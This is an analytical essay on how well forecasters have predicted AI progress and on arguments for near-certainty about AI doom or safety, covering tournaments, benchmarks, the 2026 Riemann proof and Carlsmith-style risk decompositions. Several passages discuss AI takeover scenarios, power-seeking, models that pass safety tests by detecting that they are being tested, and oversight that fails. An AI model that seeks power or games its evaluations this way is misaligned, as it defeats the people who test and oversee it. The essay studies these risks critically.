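In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the forecasts they counted as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts looked no better than anyone else, and that recent forecasters were probably repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

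Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they read as "expert" recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Forecasts by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

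Armstrong also sorted the forecasts by who made them. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54 percent of forecasts put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. We can't tell from this which group is more accurate. AI Impacts suspects that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic forecasts are more likely to get published, which would make published dates too early on average.

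The resemblance to failed forecasts is also weak evidence. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast that it would arrive by then had failed. A forecast made in 1950 or later for 70 years ahead was not yet due, so the failed forecasts were bound to cover fairly short periods.

Experts have done better on narrower questions. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach milestones such as writing a high-school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that when someone checked years later, only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90 percent confidence intervals. They had expected AI to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it hadn't.

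Their dates for human-level AI have been much less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between one survey and another a year later, the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still 69 years after the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. Putting machines to work takes time, but it is hard to believe that many of the researchers expected it to take seven decades. A year's news should rarely move a well-founded forecast this far, so nobody should have been very sure of the earlier dates.

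### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute wanted to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about human survival, and whether people who disagree about it could persuade each other. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. The questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

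Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. It also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. For AI alone, the Longterm Wiki gives the extinction figures, and the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the catastrophe figures. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years.

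| Event by 2100 | Median domain expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | about 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The median superforecaster gave odds of about 262 to 1 against extinction from AI this century, and the median expert gave about 32 to 1.

Very low figures like these may depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller for experts, most of whom already had views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the answer a thousandfold. Nobody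 had tested the effect on either group.

### Why neither side moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this hard to explain if both sides were following Bayes' rule, but easier to explain if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

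Someone who thinks the danger comes from superintelligence, and doesn't expect superintelligence within two years, should also show that pattern, giving ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. A commenter on the institute's announcement mentions that the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. The two groups may have expected the same things over the next few years but disagreed about what would follow.

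The way the tournament ran probably didn't help. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His team was a dozen people, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had never seen anyone change their mind in such a slow written exchange, and kept wanting to set up calls.

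The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. So the 3 percent figure is not a good estimate of what AI experts in general believed in 2022. But the way the experts were selected does not explain why they stayed unconvinced.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

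The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the actual outcome on each of four tests.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
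| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same improvement in language models explains all four misses, so they count as closer to one miss than to four. An event given a 2.3 percent probability should also happen about once in 43 tries, so one such event is not a serious failure by itself. Still, the superforecasters were almost 98 percent sure that this event would not happen within three years, and it did. Many of their forecasts about extinction are more confident than that and extend 75 years further.

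Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology are simply hopeful about it, and the AI specialists were more accurate only because AI happened to advance quickly.

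Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow trends, which continued, so the questions favored these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It was perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

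### Why it matters that accuracy didn't predict opinion

The institute also checked whether people's accuracy on the short-run questions correlated with their views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

People who cite the superforecasters' record as a reason to accept 0.38 percent are assuming that skill at short-run questions carries over to questions about extinction. Nobody can test this before 2100. The tournament could test a weaker claim, that good forecasters at least tend towards one opinion, but the most accurate participants' estimates were spread out like everyone else's. If they had clustered around 0.1 percent, or around 20 percent, outsiders would have had some reason to lean that way.

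A real but weak connection could have gone unnoticed. With at most 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The accuracy scores are also noisy, since they come from 38 questions, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero. Outside the tournament, one commenter noticed that several of the best-known forecasting groups and individuals give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He warned that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern only because he agrees with them.

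The olympiad result doesn't support the pessimists' case either. Someone who trusted the tournament's experts completely on the basis of the AI questions, and ignored the superforecasters, would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and be 97 percent confident that we'll avoid it.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning an AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. Most of the tournament's forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were also very low.

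### People who expected fast progress

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better at predicting its near future. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, reviewed the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey run by the AI Digest. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and their views were not typical. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

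| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity exercises) | 62% | 82% |
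| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the two research benchmarks at the top of the table, the median forecast was almost exactly right. The largest miss was on the companies' combined revenue, which grew almost fivefold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated that growth. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the two- or threefold annual growth many of them assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion.

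Participants also underestimated one kind of danger. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI's rating of how much its models could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI judged that it did, because newer models could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating such threats. The rating is a judgment about what a model could do rather than a count of attacks.

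Participants overestimated how concerned the public would be about technology. A handful expected more than 5 percent of Americans to name it as the top problem, some because they thought job losses and fears about AI safety would make concern surge. The actual share was less than an eighth of that.

As in the tournament, accuracy was little help in judging who was right about the long run. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason for the similar results may be that many people with late dates also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that high scores mean machines are close to doing everything people can.

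### Before the proofs of 2026

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, and insight, which they thought was much harder to predict. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They asked how anyone would estimate when it would be solved. In 2012 they took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close.

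Fourteen years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had found a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians used several different checkers to confirm that the steps were valid.

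The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. An AI had already solved another of them that autumn, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), OpenAI announced the solution on September 8.

Many people had recorded forecasts about these problems. In late 2025, the Metaculus forecast for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was 38 percent. The 21 forecasters on a related question gave a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. In February 2026, traders in a small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, put the chance of no accepted proof by 2028 at 75 percent.

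Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July 2026 the estimated date on another Metaculus question was still in the 2040s. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement, and that the Metaculus estimate was 2035 days before it. Mowshowitz thinks 2035 is slightly unfair to the forecasters, since many of them don't constantly update their numbers, but he doubts that their true estimate was anywhere near 2026.

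Forecasts on a more general Metaculus question moved in the wrong direction. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 39.3 percent chance that an AI working independently would solve or otherwise settle a Millennium problem, and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal, before 2030. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) later showed a 26.5 percent chance, and the median date had moved two years later. Only 14 to 17 people had taken part, and peer review is slow, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

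LEAP panelists answered a similar question in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20.4 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the experts' figure for 2040 as 60 percent.

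The superforecaster in the interview, Dan Mayland, gave a 40 percent chance for 2030, partly because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether that was a serious estimate or hype. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, announced a solution about 20 months after Hassabis spoke, which was close to his estimate.

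Mayland gave only 2 percent for 2027, and he will probably be right. The question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify until well into 2028. Mayland didn't need to know any mathematics to be almost certain, because he had read the rules. His forecast shows that an extreme probability can be justified and still tell us little about the subject people care about.

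### A forecast of 0.05 percent

Claude made a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis that was as extreme as any in this debate. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange, shared by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance that an effort of the kind described would succeed within 40 days and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Claude was thus 99.95 percent confident in the wrong answer. Its biggest mistake, as it recognized afterwards, was failing to ask why someone would pose the question, since people seldom ask about such an unlikely event unless something has happened.

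A low probability was reasonable for such a short period, but Claude's was too low. If a proof had been equally likely at any time, with a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years, its chance of arriving in a given 40 days would have been about 0.8 percent. Claude's figure was about 17 times lower than this rough estimate based on the Metaculus forecast, although Claude may have been judging one particular attempt rather than every attempt in the world.

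As with NASA's estimate for the shuttle, one notorious miss isn't enough to judge a forecaster's calibration. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, another Metaculus question, the median forecaster gave a 1 percent chance that an AI would do so before July 2025. That was a good forecast, but few people share it. Still, Claude's miss shows that a very confident forecaster can be wrong about AI progress even over a few weeks.

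Forecasters who have just been surprised can overcorrect. Before the proof, prices in a real-money market implied a 5 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Within about a week, the implied chance rose above 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

There are fewer dated forecasts of harm to check. In 2024 the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said that if an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis arrived, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". He gave no date for those problems, so the quiet weeks since the proof can't refute him. Häggström has been more specific. He thinks that within months the best AI systems may be good enough at AI research to begin improving themselves, and he will have been too early if they aren't.

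### What surprise about the pace can show

Most of the large forecasting errors since 2022 were underestimates of AI. This matters for people who are nearly certain of safety if their confidence depends on superintelligence being far away. Suppose Dora gives a 1 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and a 10 percent chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes the overall risk 0.1 percent. If the events of 2025 and 2026 persuade her to raise the first number to 50 percent, the overall risk becomes 5 percent, and she is no longer nearly certain of safety.

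Emil also says 0.1 percent, but he gets there differently. He gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving and a 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. If he became certain that it was coming, his total would only double. Pointing to the olympiad or the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute him, because he never doubted that AI would become that capable. He needs a good reason for his 0.2 percent, which he can't get from forecasts about benchmarks.

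The same arithmetic limits how much the surprises can raise someone's probability of doom. If Greta thinks superintelligence would have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone once built, then learning that it will certainly be built brings her total to only 90 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, she would have to be at least that sure that it would kill everyone once built. Fast progress might reasonably raise her 90 percent somewhat, since it leaves people less time to learn how to control such systems. How much it should rise depends on how hard the systems are to control, and none of the forecasts whose dates have passed was about that.

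## What are the arguments for near-certainty about superintelligence?

Some claims about the distant future deserve 99.9 percent confidence or more. No perpetual-motion machine will work in the year 3000, because conservation of energy, a well-tested law, rules out every possible design. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, there are exactly 13,983,816 possible choices. Because we can count every alternative, someone who buys one ticket a week for 268 years can still be 99.9 percent sure of never winning the jackpot.

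People who are nearly certain about superintelligence have to rely on arguments. Some of these arguments are better than their critics acknowledge, but most support a weaker conclusion than 99.9 percent confidence.

### Never making a fatal mistake

Yampolskiy comes closest to claiming a law. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that developers don't write an AI's goals into its code. They train it on data and then study the result, much as biologists study a newly discovered species. They delete or retrain models that fail their tests and keep those that pass, including any that pass by detecting that they are being tested. People can't foresee what a system much smarter than them will do, just as squirrels have no concept of guns or traps. Yampolskiy argues that people won't be able to control such a system by giving it orders, and that if they let it decide for them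 because it knows better, they have also given up control. Safety would then require the system never to make a mistake, because any mistake "could be the last one".

He has also surveyed impossibility results from computer science and other fields. One famous result of this kind is Rice's theorem. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. The theorem is at least as certain as the conservation of energy, but it covers much less. Although it rules out a safety test that works on all programs, engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe if they design it with the proof in mind, as they have done for a few small operating systems. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a large AI model, but the theorem doesn't make it impossible.

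Even if lasting control is impossible, extinction doesn't necessarily follow. Squirrels have no control over humans, but they are still numerous. When the interviewer suggested that a superintelligence might keep people as pets, Yampolskiy answered "It could happen" and called it one of the better outcomes. His argument therefore supports a loss of control more strongly than it supports extinction.

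The argument that humanity must never make a fatal mistake is harder to dismiss. If such a mistake has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, humanity has only a 0.1 percent chance of getting through 6,900 years. Given unlimited time, any constant risk, however small, makes disaster practically certain.

This no longer holds if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If it is 1 percent in the first year and shrinks by a tenth every year after that, the total risk over all future time is only about 9.5 percent.

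Correlation between the years also weakens the argument. A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly risk can't simply compound her average estimate, because the risk may be low in every year.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain why the risk might not fall steadily. Every safety technique depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. AI systems may help make other AI systems safer, but new abilities will sometimes outpace the techniques meant to contain them. Developers are also likely to respond to any gain in safety by building something more powerful. So dangerous periods may keep recurring.

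That is plausible, but if each dangerous period carries a 5 percent risk, it takes 135 of them for the cumulative risk to reach 99.9 percent. Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind, which may be long enough, but Altchek's figure for Yampolskiy covers a single century.

### Foreseeing the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). They don't claim to know how, but they think the outcome is predictable anyway. Similarly, someone in 1825 could have been 99.9 percent sure that everybody then alive would be dead by 2025, without knowing what any of them would die of.

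They explain this with chess in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website. A person playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves, but can easily predict that it will win. In *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, they say the book's detailed story of an AI takeover isn't a prediction, because choosing even a few plausible details makes any particular story unlikely. They are confident about the ending because they think many paths lead to it.

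MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies similar reasoning to whether AI can quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. Engineers can design AI systems specifically for mathematics and engineering, using many tools that evolution lacked. Software can also use more computing power, and training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough, so someone who doubts that AI could outperform humans has to expect all of them to fall short.

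This is a good argument about ability, but ability alone doesn't determine the outcome. In chess, the rules define winning, and one player's win is the other's loss. A superintelligence might be very good at getting what it wants and still want something that leaves room for people. A good player can also lose from a bad enough position. If Stockfish has only a king left, any competent player with a king and queen will beat it.

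Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument about what an AI would want. Suppose a company trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI may come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours because these went along with success in training, and it may not care about red barns. If it became much smarter, it might pursue those things in ways that have nothing to do with barns, which would put people in danger even if the AI had nothing against them. Yampolskiy imagines an AI that freezes the planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, though he says such examples "are not grounded in anything".

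The barn story gives a good reason to expect that training will produce goals nobody intended, but it doesn't show that practically all such goals lead to human extinction. Some goals might be modest or easy to satisfy, and an AI might also care a little about people. Cappelen and colleagues answer that harmless AIs wouldn't end the danger, because if an AI flew off into space and left humanity alone, the companies would go back to work and build one more useful to them.

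An essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, takes the idea of many routes further. In an afterword, its author defends about 98 percent confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with methods like today's. The author considers this overdetermined, meaning that several separate reasons would each be nearly enough. In the author's view, making superintelligence safe looks much harder than landing on the Moon, and even if it isn't, it will be hard in practice. Even if it is fairly easy, AI companies' plans make little sense. Even with a sound plan, the companies probably couldn't carry it out as competently as NASA, and even if some could, the most reckless wouldn't. The companies also spend most of their effort on making AI more capable.

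If these were six independent barriers, each with a 90 percent chance of stopping humanity, the chance of getting past all of them would be one in a million. The author puts it at about 2 percent, which is 20,000 times as high, so he or she evidently doesn't treat them as independent. That seems right, because a seriously worried government could both slow down the reckless companies and pay for better plans.

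Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says his colleagues are also pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for solutions and found none. How much that proves depends on how likely they were to find a solution if one existed. If they had a 90 percent chance, their failure multiplies the odds against a solution by ten. For it to multiply the odds by 1,000, they would need to have had a 99.9 percent chance, which is very high for a small group working on systems that don't exist yet.

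Harms himself thinks that non-expert readers shouldn't come away from the book as pessimistic as its authors. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, did not. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he finished the book within 24 hours and liked it more than he expected, but is still "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position.

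### Why some people are nearly certain of safety

LeCun's best-known argument is that intelligence doesn't entail a desire for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals struggle for survival and status because evolution favoured those that did, and that engineers don't need to build such drives into a machine. LeCun has also proposed AI systems that act only to fulfil objectives people give them, within limits fixed in advance. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, through years of building, testing and repairing.

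However, an AI could seek power without a drive for it. Cappelen and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro's argument, known as instrumental convergence, that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Yampolskiy's point about testing is also relevant, because developers who delete some models and keep others are selecting among them, even if unintentionally. But they also select for obedience, and most people would find more power useful too, yet few try to overthrow a government. LeCun's argument makes takeover less likely than Yampolskiy thinks, but it doesn't reduce the risk to below 0.01 percent.

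The comparison with jet engines depends on early failures being small. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because the crashes left almost everyone alive. AI developers could also learn from the first serious failure of a superintelligence if it were small, but not if it killed everyone. We can't tell from the history of aviation which to expect.

Many people find the base rate of extinction more convincing than the arguments above. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been only about 5 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than that, although the evidence is weakened by the fact that only survivors can do this calculation. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that nature won't wipe out humanity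 this century has a good case.

The long record is weak evidence about superintelligence, which didn't exist in any of those centuries. Past technologies are a closer comparison, but there are far fewer of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts the chance of failure after *n* successes in a row at 1 in *n* + 2. By that rule, the chance would fall to 0.1 percent only after humanity had survived 998 inventions as dangerous as superintelligence. There have been only a handful that anyone seriously expected to threaten everyone, such as nuclear weapons.

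### Arguments with many steps

The remaining argument for near-certain safety is that doom requires many things to go wrong. This makes the claim of doom conjunctive, meaning that it is true only if all its parts are true. A disjunctive claim is true if at least one part is. The probability of a conjunction is the product of its parts' probabilities, with each calculated on the assumption that the earlier parts are true. Adding a part can never make a conjunction more likely or a disjunction less likely.

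Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the standard example. He divided the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
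| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently take power from practically all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He later raised his total to more than 10 percent. The same six premises would have to average 99.98 percent each to yield 99.9 percent. Even short arguments have this problem. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reduces the argument to three questions, but three premises would still have to average 99.97 percent each, and questions answered with that much confidence would hardly be unsettled.

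To reach 0.1 percent, the six premises need to average only about 32 percent. A sceptic with moderate doubts about each step therefore ends up nearly certain of safety. Yudkowsky warned against this kind of result in *the multiple stage fallacy*. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

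Yudkowsky described three mistakes that can make an estimate too low when people multiply the probabilities of an event's stages. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. For example, a candidate who has won four times against expectations is probably stronger than he seemed. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to give every stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages.

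Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example. Kaufman objected that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He was right that there is nothing wrong with multiplying probabilities, but choosing the right ones is difficult.

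The error can be large when all the doubts have the same source. Suppose Hana is 90 percent sure that AI will behave like ordinary software. Each of the six premises has a 26 percent chance of being true if she is right and an 80 percent chance if she is wrong. The average for each premise is about 31 percent, and multiplying the six averages together gives a 0.1 percent chance of doom. But her beliefs actually imply a chance of about 2.6 percent, almost 30 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which she is wrong about AI.

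Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many routes to an outcome, and slightly overestimates each, will get a total that is much too high. People usually just call the case for something "disjunctive" without writing down the sum, so nobody can check the numbers. Harms gives the example of someone who assumes a 99 percent chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, simply because 99 percent feels reasonable for a year nobody knows anything about. The result is a 63 percent chance of doom.

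Soares has described survival, rather than doom, as the outcome that requires several things to go right. Researchers have to solve the technical problem in time, a leading company has to recognize and use the solution, and its rivals have to hold back. He accepts that these are correlated, since a humanity competent enough to do one would be more likely to do the others. He says his estimate of survival therefore can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many obstacles he lists. To be 99.9 percent confident in doom, he would have to put that chance at no more than 1 in 1,000.

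Optimists about building superintelligence also need several things to be true. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure that all of them are true, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. A commenter replied that the book isn't arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin. Both are right, because a 10 percent chance would rule out near-certain safety but falls far short of the book's claim that everyone will die.

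### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity might survive. Science may never produce extremely powerful AI. Humanity may ban it. Powerful AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy us. Or people may reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. Doom happens only if all four fail. They count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful human choice as doom, but not a future in which AI governs and people still run their own lives.

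They give each way out a probability assuming the earlier ones have failed, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the four are related. The table shows the result when all four have the same chance of working.

| Chance that each way out works | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 82% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 0.025% | 99.9% |

A very pessimistic person might give each of the four ways humanity could survive only a 10 percent chance, which still leaves about a one in three chance of survival overall. To be 99.9 percent sure of doom, that person would have to give the four ways an average chance of about 1 in 4,000.

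A lasting ban on superintelligence alone probably has a better than 0.1 percent chance. Governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons, and Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident could persuade them to act again. But the ban would have to last thousands of years, and each country would be tempted to cheat. Yampolskiy himself told his interviewer that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. If he thinks a lasting agreement has even a 1 percent chance, his probability of doom can't be higher than 99 percent.

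Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by discussing only what happens if someone does build superintelligence. That leaves two ways humanity could avoid doom, and to be 99.9 percent confident of doom, one can give each only about a 1 in 2,000 chance. One of them, that the AI has harmless goals, covers a wide range of possibilities. An AI might care only about mathematics, keep humans in something like a wildlife reserve, or let them live on planets it has no use for. Each may be unlikely, but someone 99.9 percent sure of doom has to be nearly certain that none will happen.

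Near-certain safety looks much easier to reach in the table, since it takes only an 82 percent chance of success for each of the four ways to avoid doom. Cappelen and colleagues don't think people can be that confident in all four. Rapid progress makes a scientific barrier doubtful, competition makes a ban difficult, and an AI may come into conflict with people over resources. Oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years. They conclude that the chance of doom is at least 5 percent.

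One of their examples shows how much the optimist has to assume. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that science or a ban stops extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of doom under 5 percent, the other two ways of avoiding it together need at least a 75 percent chance of working. To keep it under 0.1 percent, they need at least 99.5 percent. A person who is nearly certain of safety must therefore be extremely confident in at least one way of avoiding doom or fairly confident in several. Fair confidence in several is enough only if the failure of one doesn't make the others much more likely to fail.

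### One estimate and a reply

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review listed five ways humanity might escape a misaligned superintelligence and gave each a probability, again conditional on the earlier ways having failed. Harms wrote a long reply to the review.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance of doom that remains |
|---|---|---|
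| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The result is far from near-certain safety. Bentham's Bulldog calls even a 2.6 percent risk "totally fucking insane" and estimates a separate risk of about 8 percent that people will use AI to cause a similar disaster.

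Harms argues that the estimate contains all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky described. The second and third ways out overlap, because several of the better methods in the third, such as rewarding good behaviour in many different situations, are versions of the ordinary training that has already failed by then. Harms would combine the two into one step. He also thinks the list leaves out some dangers, including one rogue AI among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human influence without any attack.

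Harms is especially critical of the 60 percent chance given to a near miss. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance, all five together have a chance of about one in three. Harms objects to splitting a claim into stages to make it look unlikely, but he does that here. He seems to do it on purpose, since he borrows the calculation from Bentham's Bulldog.

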